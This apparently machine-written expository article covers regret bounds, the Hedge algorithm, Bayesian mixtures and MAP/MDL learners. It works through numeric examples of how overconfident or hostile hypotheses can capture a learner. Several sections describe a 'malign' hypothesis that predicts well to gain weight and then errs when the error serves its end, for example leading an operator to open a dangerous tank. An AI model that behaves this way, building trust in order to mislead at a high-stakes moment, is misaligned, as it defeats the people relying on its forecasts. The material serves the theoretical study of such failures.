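# Regret bounds and Bayesian posteriors as protection against hostile and overconfident hypotheses

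## How a single hypothesis can capture a learner

Online learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learner makes a prediction, sees the outcome and corrects itself, one data item at a time. Bayesian inference, an older framework, describes the same process as revising degrees of belief in a set of hypotheses. Both kinds of learner often keep many rival hypotheses, give each a weight, and shift weight towards those that have predicted well.

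Weighting hypotheses by their past accuracy works as long as past accuracy is a fair guide to future accuracy. It fails when one hypothesis captures the learner, meaning that it gains enough weight to decide what the learner predicts or does, and then errs. That hypothesis may have been lucky and overconfident, or it may be hostile and predict well only until an error serves its purpose. Theory offers two protections. A regret bound limits how much worse the learner's total performance can be than that of its best hypothesis. A Bayesian posterior gives the learner a degree of belief in each hypothesis, which it can consult before acting.

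### The prediction game

In each round, every hypothesis gives a prediction, the learner weights these and combines them into its own prediction, the outcome appears, and the learner updates the weights. Online-learning writers call the hypotheses experts, though an expert can be any rule. In *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025), the experts are weather models that each predict a temperature, the learner's prediction is their weighted average, and the outcome is the measured temperature.

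The mixture prediction averages all the experts' predictions by their current weights. The simplest alternative is to copy whichever expert has done best so far, which Rathmanner and Hutter call "follow the leader" in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Its Bayesian counterpart is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest weight, so a MAP learner is by design captured by a single hypothesis.

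The standard textbook treatment is Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019). Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword explains that ordinary statistics assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas in online learning the source of the data need not be random and may even work against the learner.

### Weights, losses and regret

Suppose a learner forecasts rain with two hypotheses. The cautious one gives rain a probability of 0.7 every day and the bold one gives it 0.99. Before any data the learner gives each a prior weight of one half. After each day, Bayes' rule turns the old weights into posterior weights:

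P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. After one rainy day, the weight of the bold hypothesis is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.70), or 59 per cent.

The table covers six days, five wet and one dry. Each forecast's score is its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits. A forecast of one half has a loss of one bit, and full confidence in the right outcome has a loss of zero.

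| Day | Weather | Bold hypothesis's weight that morning | Learner's probability of rain | Loss: cautious | Loss: bold | Loss: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 50% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 2 | rain | 59% | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 3 | rain | 67% | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | rain | 74% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 5 | rain | 80% | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
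| 6 | dry | 85% | 0.95 | 1.74 | 6.64 | 4.22 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | | 4.31 | 6.72 | 5.06 |

By the sixth morning the bold hypothesis holds 85 per cent of the weight, which increases the learner's loss when the day turns out dry. A MAP learner would have lost the full 6.64 bits that day. The dry day cuts the bold hypothesis's weight to 16 per cent.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight, here 5.06 − 4.31, or 0.75 bits. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, notes that the comparison is only with the best rule in a restricted set. Cesa-Bianchi explains that the field settled for comparing the learner with other predictors on the same data because there is no expected error to measure without a distribution behind that data.

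A regret bound is a proved upper limit on regret. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the sum of each hypothesis's prior weight times the probability that hypothesis gave the sequence, so it is at least as large as any one of those products. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the resulting bound for log loss, which is that on every finite sequence, regret relative to a hypothesis is at most the negative logarithm of its prior weight. If two hypotheses each have a prior weight of one half, the learner's regret relative to either is at most one bit for any sequence of weather.

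Many other theorems need bounded loss, meaning that the loss in a single round has a fixed maximum. Squared error on a probability is at most 1, and on the dry day it was 0.98 for the bold forecast and 0.49 for the cautious one. Log loss has no maximum. If the bold hypothesis had given dry weather one chance in a million, its log loss on day six would have been about 20 bits. A probability of zero would have made the loss infinite and permanently removed the hypothesis from the mixture. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, study losses that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous, as with trading strategies. The usual choices of learning rate no longer apply, and the best achievable regret grows faster with the number of rounds as the extremes get heavier.

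Realizability is the assumption that the true process is in the learner's set of hypotheses and has positive prior weight. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and the two hypotheses are 0.7 and 0.5, the assumption holds, and the posterior weight of 0.7 tends to one. Misspecification is the case where no hypothesis in the set is true. Suppose the coin is fair, and the learner gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses that put heads at 0.9 and at 0.1. Whenever heads lead tails by two, the first hypothesis is 81 times as credible as the second, and the learner expects heads with probability 0.89. When tails lead by two, the reverse holds. The lead keeps changing sides, so the learner keeps switching between two confident, wrong forecasts. Its total regret relative to the better hypothesis never exceeds one bit, but it loses about 1.74 bits a toss, while a forecaster who always gave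 heads a probability of one half would lose 1.

*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) lists this endless oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and poor estimates of hidden variables. The bound on predictive loss holds even in these cases.

### Three threats

The bold rain forecast is an overconfident hypothesis because it gives extreme probabilities that the facts do not support. Its errors are unrelated to how much damage a wrong forecast would do on a given day, and it usually loses its weight after the first few errors.

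A hostile hypothesis predicts well to gain weight, then errs when the error serves some end. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarises the strategy as "be good at predicting, then exert malign influence". Until the chosen moment, its predictions can be identical to those of an honest hypothesis, in which case the learner cannot tell the two apart using any amount of earlier data.

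The remaining threat lies outside the set of hypotheses, in an environment that picks outcomes against the learner. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of adversary. An adaptive adversary can choose any outcome based on what the learner has done so far, an oblivious one fixes the whole sequence beforehand, and a stochastic one draws outcomes from a distribution. Brendan McMahan's *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) points out that an adversary need not be malicious. The term mostly means that no assumptions are made about where the outcomes come from.

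Regret bounds protect a learner against the worst possible data, and in one sense they also protect it against bad hypotheses. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates a classical theorem for losses between 0 and 1, of the kind that the Hedge algorithm satisfies, and stresses that it holds for any set of experts, including experts that adapt during the game. The theorem therefore covers hostile hypotheses, but its protection is limited to the losses it counts.

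A learner gives prior weight 0.1 to an honest hypothesis and 0.9 to a hostile one. Their predictions are identical for 999 rounds, so the weights do not change. In round 1,000, the learner must predict whether a chemical tank is dangerous to open. The honest hypothesis gives a 0.99 probability of danger, the hostile one gives 0.01, and the mixture gives 0.108. An operator who accepts risks below 20 per cent therefore opens the tank, which turns out to be dangerous. The learner's regret relative to the honest hypothesis over all 1,000 rounds is 3.20 bits, within the bound of 3.32. The hostile hypothesis's weight then falls to 8 per cent, but the operator has already opened the tank.

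Log loss penalized that round like any other bad forecast because the score did not include the stakes. Measuring loss as actual damage would include them, but the bound then grows with the most damage a single round can do. Paul Christiano works this out in *low stakes alignment*, a post about training AI systems whose individual decisions matter little. He aims for a shortfall of order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most damage any one of them can do, and k is the delay before the system can learn from its data. That figure is reassuring only while ρ is small compared with everything at stake.

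Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) generalize this criticism in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The usual goal is for average regret per round to shrink to zero, which a learner can achieve while making arbitrarily bad mistakes, provided they become rare enough. The goal therefore rests on the unstated assumption that every mistake can be repaired. They also note that in the standard game, the learner and its comparator are evaluated on the same sequence of inputs. If a bad action spoils every later round, the comparator must play those spoiled rounds too, so the harm cancels out when their losses are compared.

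### A belief and a ceiling

Regret bounds and Bayesian posteriors can use the same arithmetic, but they support different interpretations of the resulting weights. Hedge multiplies each hypothesis's weight by exp(−learning rate × loss). With log loss in natural units and a learning rate of one, that multiplier is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observed outcome, and Hedge becomes Bayes' rule.

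A posterior is no better than the prior it started from. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine two gamblers who watch a roulette ball land on zero suspiciously often. One trusts the casino, while the other has heard rumours of corruption. If the first starts with one chance in a thousand that the table is rigged, the second starts with one in ten, and the run of zeros is fifty times more likely at a rigged table, Bayes' rule takes the first to about 5 per cent and the second to about 85. Neither has made a mistake. Sterkenburg describes the mainstream Bayesian view as accepting that the prior expresses assumptions about the world that nobody can justify in any absolute sense.

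A regret bound doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. The prior still affects the size of the bound, so if a hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, the learner can lose about 20 bits more than that hypothesis before catching up with it. The bound holds on every sequence, including those that the prior treated as nearly impossible. But it limits only the total excess loss, which can all occur in one round or be spread over a thousand. The bound is also relative to the experts' losses. The temperature study notes that if all the experts do badly, the learner's own loss can be arbitrarily high.

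In the tank example, the posterior was more useful than the regret bound. At the start of round 1,000, the learner gave 10 per cent probability to the honest hypothesis, which predicted disaster with near certainty. A cautious learner could have noticed the disagreement between its hypotheses and queried a trusted source before touching the valve. A regret bound gives no such warning. But the warning depended on that 10 per cent. If the honest hypothesis had had a prior weight of one in a billion, the learner would have had the same evidence and no visible reason to stop.

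### The universal prior

Much of the argument about hostile hypotheses concerns a prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computable hypothesis as a program for a fixed universal computer and gives each program the weight 2^−length, with length in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this weight by noting that a fraction 2^−n of all bit strings of some great length begin with a given n-bit program. A program ten bits longer than another therefore gets about a thousandth of its weight. The prior probability of a sequence is the sum of the weights of all minimal programs whose output begins with it. Suppose "alternate 0 and 1 forever" takes 20 bits and "alternate for a thousand steps, then print only zeros" takes 60. Both fit the first thousand symbols perfectly, but the first has about a trillion times the weight because of the prior alone. A mixture with these weights has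 a regret bound of n bits against any n-bit program, which is why some writers treat it as an ideal of prediction. Sterkenburg is sceptical because no computer can calculate the prior and because the weights depend on the choice of universal computer, which the theory does not settle. Christiano raised a different worry, that some short programs simulate worlds whose inhabitants would predict well in order to gain influence.

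### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theorems can establish which guarantees hold on every sequence, or on every sequence of a stated kind, and how those guarantees depend on prior weight. Whether a real learner's set includes an honest hypothesis with non-negligible prior weight depends on the learner, and a proof has to assume the answer. Simulations with a few explicit hypotheses can estimate how long capture typically lasts and how much loss it causes. Someone choosing between a mixture and a MAP learner will want these estimates as well as the worst-case bound.

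The debate over the universal prior is about how much weight hostile hypotheses would hold in an idealised learner. Nobody can run that learner, so the evidence consists of arguments about program length and should be weighed as argument. For trained neural networks, a more basic question is whether the picture of weighted hypotheses fits at all, because a network stores one set of parameters and no list of competing hypotheses. Christiano concedes that the regret bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, requires convex losses, which networks do not have. He still expects something similar to hold, on heuristic grounds, and says he would revise that view if experiments went against it.

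## Theorems that hold for any sequence of outcomes

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1997, is the best-known algorithm with a guarantee that holds for arbitrary data. Its regret bound and the Bayesian one follow from the same few lines of algebra, and they differ mostly because the learner is scored differently.

### How Hedge works

Hedge starts with N experts, each with weight 1/N, and a positive number η, the learning rate. Every round has four steps.

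1. The learner divides its trust among the experts in proportion to their weights.
2. The losses of all the experts appear, each a number between 0 and 1.
3. The learner's own loss is the weighted average of those losses.
4. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

The weighted average in step 3 is the expected loss of a learner that must follow a single expert and draws one at random, using the weights as probabilities. Other learners can blend the experts' predictions, as the temperature forecasters did. If the loss is convex, the loss of the blended prediction is never more than the weighted average, so the guarantee applies to these learners too.

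A learner that follows one expert at a time needs the random draw. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states a theorem that an adversary can make any deterministic learner lose in every round. The adversary works out which expert the learner will choose, gives that expert a loss of 1 and gives all the others 0. After T rounds, the learner has lost T and the N experts have lost T in total, so at least one expert has lost no more than T/N. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the learner loses 10,000 and the best expert loses at most 10. If the learner draws at random, the adversary can know the probabilities but must set the losses before it sees which expert is drawn.

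The learning rate η determines how quickly Hedge shifts weight between experts. As η grows without limit, Hedge turns into "follow the leader". *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple sequence that defeats this rule. One expert has losses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. From the second round on, the expert with the lower total loss so far always loses next, so the learner loses nearly every round while each expert loses only about half the time. Over 10,000 rounds the regret is about 5,000. Hedge with a suitable learning rate has a regret of at most 59 on any sequence of that length with two experts.

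### The proof

De Rooij and colleagues split the regret into two parts using an intermediate quantity, the mix loss:

mix loss = −(1/η) × ln(sum over experts of weight × exp(−η × loss))

For the first part, imagine that the learner never rescales its weights. An expert with total loss L then finishes with weight (1/N) × exp(−ηL). The sum inside the logarithm is the fraction of the total weight that survives the round. Multiplying these fractions over all rounds gives the final total weight, so the mix losses add up to −(1/η) × ln(final total weight). That total is at least as large as the best expert's share of it. If the best expert's total loss is L*, it follows that

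total mix loss ≤ L* + (ln N)/η

The second part compares the mix loss with the learner's real loss. The real loss is higher, but by at most η/8 in any round. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that for any random quantity X between 0 and 1, the logarithm of the average of exp(−ηX) is at most −η × (average of X) + η²/8. De Rooij and colleagues call the difference between the two losses the mixability gap. Adding it up over T rounds gives

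regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when the learner reacts too slowly, and the second when it reacts too strongly. The two are equal, and their sum is smallest, at η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

Nothing in the argument depends on where the losses come from, so the bound holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1.

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.074. At this rate, an expert that suffers the maximum loss in a round loses about 7 per cent of its weight relative to an expert that suffers none. Each of the two terms in the bound is about 93, so the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263. *Combining Strategies Efficiently* (Koolen, 2011) notes that extra experts can only lower the loss of the best one, but they raise the regret bound, so the learner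 does best with a reasonably sized set of reasonable experts.

The experts don't have to start with equal weights. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) proves the first part for any prior, with ln(1/prior weight) in place of ln N. At the learning rate above, an expert with a prior weight of one in a million has a ceiling of about 279 instead of 186.

The learning rate in the proof also requires knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can lower its rate as it goes. With a rate of 2√(ln N / t) in round t, its regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln N) for every T, a bound that Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019) restate in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. In the example, not knowing T raises the bound from 186 to 263.

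Koolen gives another version of the bound that depends on L*, the number of mistakes the best expert makes. With N experts, the learner's expected number of mistakes exceeds L* by at most √(2L* ln N) + ln N. If the best of 1,000 experts makes 100 mistakes, the learner should expect at most about 44 more than that. If the best expert makes none, the learner should expect at most 7.

### What the lower bound means

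No algorithm can improve much on Hedge in the worst case. If a separate fair coin toss sets each expert's loss to 0 or 1 in every round, any learner expects to lose 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The experts also lose 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, but the luckiest of 1,000 will typically finish about 3.2 standard deviations below that, near 4,840. Expected regret is therefore about 160 for any algorithm, so every algorithm has at least one sequence on which its regret is at least that high. Hedge's upper bound of 186 is not much higher.

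*Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning with Expert Advice* (Orabona and Pal, 2015) turns this argument into an explicit formula for finite N and T. As both grow, the formula approaches √(T ln N / 2), which is also the upper bound. The formula is weak at moderate sizes. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds it is negative, so the direct calculation above is more informative there.

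In the coin-tossing example the best expert has no skill, so a learner that copied it afterwards would gain nothing. The learner incurs regret of order √T because it can't tell luck from skill during the game. Regret of this size need not mean that a bad hypothesis dominates the learner's predictions.

Regret can stop growing when one expert is better than the rest on average. Mourtada and Gaïffas study losses drawn independently each round from a fixed distribution, where the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ. Hedge with the decreasing learning rate then has an expected regret relative to that expert of at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ, however many rounds are played. For 1,000 experts and a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 526, which is lower than the general bound only after roughly 40,000 rounds. With a fixed learning rate, Hedge's regret can keep growing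 like √T even on data this easy.

Follow the leader also does well on data of this kind, because the leader eventually stops changing. De Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop algorithm alternates between following the leader and a self-tuning version of Hedge. Up to constant factors, it matches follow the leader on easy data and keeps the worst-case guarantee on hostile data.

### Bayes' rule is Hedge with log loss

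Hedge becomes Bayes' rule when the learning rate is one and the loss is log loss in natural units (nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits). The mix loss then simplifies too. It becomes −ln(sum of weight × probability), which is the log loss of the mixture prediction itself. The learner's real loss and its mix loss are now the same number, so the mixability gap is zero, as van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018) point out in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*. The term ηT/8 disappears from the proof and leaves only the first part, which is the bound that Sterkenburg states:

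regret ≤ ln(1/prior weight)

For 1,000 hypotheses with equal prior weights, the bound is 6.9 nats, or just under 10 bits, and it doesn't depend on the number of rounds. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this arguably the simplest result one can imagine in online learning. The theorem holds even though log loss can be infinite, because its proof doesn't use Hoeffding's inequality, the only step that required a cap on the loss.

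This bound has a matching lower bound. Suppose that each of the 1,000 hypotheses predicts a different sequence with certainty. The probabilities that a learner gives to those sequences add up to at most one, so it must give at least one of them a probability of 1/1,000 or less. If that sequence occurs, the learner loses at least about 10 bits, while the correct hypothesis loses nothing.

Bayes' rule gives an exact figure for regret as well as a ceiling. A hypothesis's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by the probability it gave the data and divided by the probability the mixture gave the data. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

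regret relative to a hypothesis = log(posterior weight / prior weight)

In the chemical tank example, the weight of the honest hypothesis rose from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, a factor of 9.2, so the regret was 3.20 bits. The regret reaches its ceiling only when the learner is certain of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis has lost weight since the start, the regret is negative, and the learner has done better than the hypothesis.

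### Infinitely many hypotheses

Many models have a continuous parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Any exact value of the bias has zero prior weight, so log(1/prior weight) is infinite and the bound above is useless. But neighbouring values make nearly the same predictions, so the learner can use their combined weight.

Van der Hoeven and colleagues work through the coin example with the Krichevsky-Trofimov forecaster. Before toss t, it gives heads the probability (heads so far + ½)/t, so after seven heads in nine tosses it gives heads 0.75. The forecaster is the Bayesian mixture over all possible biases, with a prior that somewhat favours biases near 0 and 1. Its regret relative to the best fixed bias is at most ln(2√T), which is 7.6 bits over 10,000 tosses. This bound now depends on T, but a hundred times as many tosses adds only 3.3 bits.

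Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, extend the result to regression models with many parameters, on data that an adversary may have chosen. They start by comparing the learner with a small cloud of parameter settings instead of a single one. The mixture's total log loss is at most the average loss over the cloud plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud and the prior, a measure of how much information it takes to get from one to the other. A wide cloud is cheap in information but includes inaccurate settings, while a narrow one is accurate and expensive. With the best width, the regret relative to any parameter vector θ is at most

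‖θ‖²/(2ν²) + (n/2) × ln(1 + Tcν²/n)

Here n is the number of parameters, ν² is each parameter's prior variance, and c is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. The inputs must have length at most one. In logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, c can be set to 1. With ten parameters, a prior variance of 1 and a comparison vector of length 3, the regret is at most 39 nats (56 bits) over 10,000 rounds and at most 73 bits over 100,000 rounds.

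The first term grows with the distance between the good setting and the centre of the prior. The second grows with the logarithm of T, and Kakade and Ng prove that for linear regression with Gaussian noise no other prediction method has a better worst case. They analyse Bayesian methods this way because people often choose a model that is convenient to compute with, without believing its assumptions.

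Computation is the main obstacle to using the logistic result. The learner has to average over the whole posterior every round, and there is no exact formula for that average. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) notes that earlier work on efficient methods largely moved away from Bayesian algorithms for this reason. It proposes a version of the mixture whose posterior can be sampled with a manageable amount of computation, while the regret still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

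Some methods that look less Bayesian belong to the same family. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that online gradient descent, which moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the latest loss, is a form of exponential weighting. The prior is Gaussian, the losses are replaced by linear approximations, and the learner plays the mean of the resulting distribution. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) likewise treats a single exponential-weights update as both a Bayesian step and a step of two standard optimisation methods.

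### Which loss, which learning rate, which use of the weights

Given this overlap, "regret or Bayes" poorly describes a designer's choice. The table gives the guarantees for 1,000 experts with equal prior weights and 10,000 rounds.

| Loss | Learning rate | What the learner does with the weights | Ceiling on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss from 0 to 1 | 0.074 | draws one expert at random | 186 |
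| Any loss from 0 to 1 | 1 | draws one expert at random | 1,257 |
| Squared error on a number from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | predicts the weighted average | 13.8 |
| Log loss, in nats | 1 | predicts with the mixture | 6.9 |
| Any loss from 0 to 1 | unlimited | copies the leader | none of use: regret can reach about 9,990 |

The second row gives the upper bound for a learner that applies the Bayesian learning rate to losses that are not logarithms of probabilities. The proof still works, but the mixability term alone adds 1,250 to the bound. The learner may do much better than this on favorable data.

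Squared error also never exceeds 1, but its ceiling is 13.8 instead of 186 because the loss is curved. When experts disagree, the loss of their average prediction is therefore strictly lower than the average of their losses. At a learning rate of up to one half, this reduction is at least as large as the mixability gap. A learner that must pick one expert doesn't get this reduction. Koolen similarly concludes that yes-or-no forecasting is harder than probability forecasting, because its bound grows with the best expert's mistakes while the bound for probability forecasting does not.

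The same divide appears when the comparison is with a forecaster who knows the true process. Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, consider outcomes that follow any computable probability distribution. Expected regret per round falls like 1/√T for general bounded losses and like 1/T for log loss. They also show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret per round for bounded losses is at most of order 1/√(Tδ). At 99 per cent confidence, this bound is ten times the basic rate. Without further assumptions, no bound of this form can have a substantially better dependence on δ.

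As in the tank example, log loss still does not measure the stakes. A learning rate below one can be safer when every model is wrong.

### An overconfident hypothesis with nearly all the weight

Suppose that an overconfident hypothesis has a weight of 0.999 and gives the actual outcome a probability of one in a million. A sober hypothesis has the remaining 0.001 and gives the outcome a probability of one half. The mixture gives it

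0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.000501

The mixture therefore loses 10.96 bits. The sober hypothesis loses 1 bit, so the mixture's regret relative to it is 9.96 bits. The overconfident hypothesis and a MAP learner each lose 19.93 bits. After the update, the sober hypothesis holds 99.8 per cent of the weight, so capture has ended in a single round.

Nearly all of the probability that the mixture gave the outcome came from the hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight. The mixture's probability cannot fall below that contribution, however extreme the overconfident hypothesis becomes. If the overconfident hypothesis had given the outcome a probability of zero, the mixture would have lost 10.97 bits, while the MAP learner's loss would have been infinite.

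The floor depends on the sober hypothesis's prior weight. If that weight had been one in a million, the mixture would have lost 19.35 bits, and the sober hypothesis would have had only a third of the weight afterwards. After a second error of the same kind, the mixture would have lost another 2.6 bits, and the overconfident hypothesis would have had almost no weight left. The total regret would have approached 19.93 bits, the ceiling for that prior weight.

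Milder overconfidence takes longer to expose. If a hypothesis gives each actual outcome a probability of one quarter and the sober hypothesis gives it one half, the odds in favour of the overconfident hypothesis halve every round. Starting from odds of 999 to 1, it keeps most of the weight for about ten rounds. The learner's total regret approaches the same 9.97 bits, but builds up gradually over those and later rounds.

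In the original case, Hedge shifts weight much more slowly if the loss is the absolute error of the forecast. The overconfident hypothesis loses almost exactly 1 and the sober one loses 0.5. At the learning rate of 0.074, one such round reduces the overconfident hypothesis's relative weight by less than 4 per cent, and the two weights become equal after about 186 rounds. Log loss at a learning rate of one reduced it by a factor of 500,000 in a single round. This speed is useful against overconfidence, but an honest hypothesis loses weight just as fast if it gives a tiny probability to one badly recorded outcome.

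In either case, the weights move only after the error, which is too late against a hostile hypothesis that needs only one.

### Mixture against MAP

The gap between the mixture and the MAP learner is clearest when the hypotheses are deterministic. Suppose there are N hypotheses, each predicting a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, and one of them is true. The learner discards a hypothesis as soon as it makes a wrong prediction. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) compares two ways of using the remaining hypotheses.

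The first is a weighted majority vote, which the mixture learner uses when it has to name an outcome. Each wrong vote eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never eliminated, so if the learner makes k errors, that hypothesis's prior weight is at most 2^−k. With equal prior weights, this limits the learner to log₂ N errors, or at most 9 for 1,000 hypotheses.

The second is to predict with the single most credible remaining hypothesis. Each error removes that hypothesis but may remove no others, so the learner could go through every false hypothesis in turn and make up to N − 1 errors, which is 999 when N = 1,000.

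An example adapted from Hutter reaches that limit. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses about when a machine will break down, and under hypothesis i it works for exactly i days. The prior slightly favours earlier dates, and the machine in fact works for 1,000 days. From the second day on, the MAP learner predicts a breakdown every morning and is wrong 999 times. On almost all of those mornings only one hypothesis predicts a breakdown, so the majority vote predicts that the machine will work and makes at most one error.

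This matters for hostile hypotheses because a MAP learner can follow each of them in turn. A hostile hypothesis only has to be slightly more credible than its rivals when it errs. To mislead the majority vote, however, hostile hypotheses that make the same error in the same round must together hold at least half the remaining weight.

With unequal prior weights, the majority makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. There is also a gap between choosing one hypothesis and combining them all when the hypotheses give probabilities. Much of this work concerns the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined code for itself and the data. If a hypothesis's own code length is the negative logarithm of its prior weight, MDL and MAP make the same choice. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential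 Prediction* gives an error bound proportional to 1/w for MDL and one proportional to ln(1/w) for the Bayesian mixture. At a prior weight of one in a million, the bounds are a million for MDL and about 14 for the mixture, before constants. Poland and Hutter (2005) prove in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that MDL's exponentially worse bound is sharp even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias.

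Hutter proves that MAP predictions still converge to the true probabilities, including those for the whole infinite future, if the true process is one of a countable set of hypotheses. For smooth families of models with independent data and a reasonable prior, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* reports that MDL and the mixture behave similarly. The worst cases require a set of hypotheses that allows them and an unlucky ranking of those hypotheses by credibility.

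Kakade and Ng find a smaller but lasting disadvantage for MAP learners in regression. For logistic regression with a sufficiently narrow prior, their bound on the MAP learner's loss is four times the best parameter's loss plus a logarithmic term, whereas the mixture's bound is the best parameter's loss plus a logarithmic term. The factor of four may be an artefact of the proof, but they show that some gap is real in linear regression by constructing data on which a MAP learner's squared-error loss is at least 3T/8, while a fixed parameter's is T/4. The MAP learner predicts as if its current estimate were exact, while the mixture widens its forecast where the posterior is still uncertain and so loses less when an outcome there is unexpected.

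Averaging over hypotheses does not prevent the extra errors caused by late feedback. If the learner must forecast h steps ahead, a false hypothesis can cause h wrong forecasts before the first one can be checked, and Hutter multiplies both error bounds by h. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 30-day forecast, the bounds are about 299 errors for the majority and 29,970 for MAP. For forecasts of the entire future, neither learner has an error bound based on the number of hypotheses. Hutter's example uses two hypotheses, one predicting ones forever and the other predicting n ones followed by zeros. They agree for the first n steps, and n can be arbitrarily large.

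## When no hypothesis is right or the scores are corrupted

The Bayesian bound still holds when none of the hypotheses is true, but it limits only the mixture's total log loss. A user may care more about how many yes-or-no questions the learner gets wrong, or about which hypothesis to believe. Low log loss usually brings good results on both when one of the hypotheses is true, but when none is, the posterior can favour bad hypotheses while the mixture stays within its bound.

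### Lucky classifiers

A classifier is a rule that labels each input yes or no. Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so one standard method turns a classifier into a forecast by assuming that the classifier errs with the same probability on every input. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that when this assumption is false, the posterior can favour bad classifiers no matter how much data arrives.

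Their construction has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose the good one errs on 20 per cent of inputs and each bad one on 35 per cent. Every bad classifier is right on the easy inputs, which are 30 per cent of the total. On each hard input, a bad classifier has a 50 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others.

After 10,000 inputs, about 7,000 of them hard, any particular bad classifier has a chance of about 2^−7,000 of a perfect record. But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of roughly the first 2^7,000 will have made no mistakes. The prior in the theorem declines only slightly faster than 1/k for the kth classifier, so this lucky one started with a weight of about 2^−7,000. The good classifier started with a large weight, but its roughly 2,000 mistakes give it a log loss of about 7,220 bits, which reduces that weight by a factor of about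 2^7,220. The lucky classifier therefore has about 2^220 times the posterior weight of the good one. On the next hard input it does no better than a coin toss, and when it fails, another lucky classifier takes its place. A MAP learner therefore keeps making mistakes on 35 per cent of inputs. With a small change to the construction, the mixture's yes-or-no answers are no better.

The mixture keeps its log-loss bound throughout, and its log loss is even lower than the good classifier's. On an easy input the bad classifiers agree, so the mixture gives the right label a probability near one. On a hard input they split, and the mixture loses about one bit. It loses 0.70 bits per input on average, while the good classifier, which is 80 per cent confident every time, loses 0.72. The mixture's probabilities reflect which inputs are hard, which improves a probability forecast but doesn't help a learner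 that has to answer yes or no.

The log-loss bound limits mistakes, because each wrong answer adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss. If the best classifier errs on 20 per cent of inputs, the bound guarantees only that the mixture errs on at most about 72 per cent in the long run, whereas tossing a coin would err on about 50 per cent.

A regret bound stated in mistakes gives much better protection. If the good classifier has a prior weight of one half, Hedge with a learning rate of 0.024 makes at most 59 more mistakes in expectation than that classifier over 10,000 inputs, or about 2,059 in total, compared with about 3,500 for the MAP learner. Bayes' rule on these forecasts is also a form of Hedge, but its learning rate is ln((1 − θ)/θ), where θ is the error rate that the forecast assumes. This rate is 1.39 at θ = 0.2 and grows without limit as θ approaches zero, the value that best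 fits a lucky classifier.

Grünwald and Langford give another remedy, which is to choose the classifier with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m)

where m is the number of inputs. After 10,000 inputs the good classifier scores about 0.22. The lucky one scores 0.49 despite its perfect record, because its prior weight was so small.

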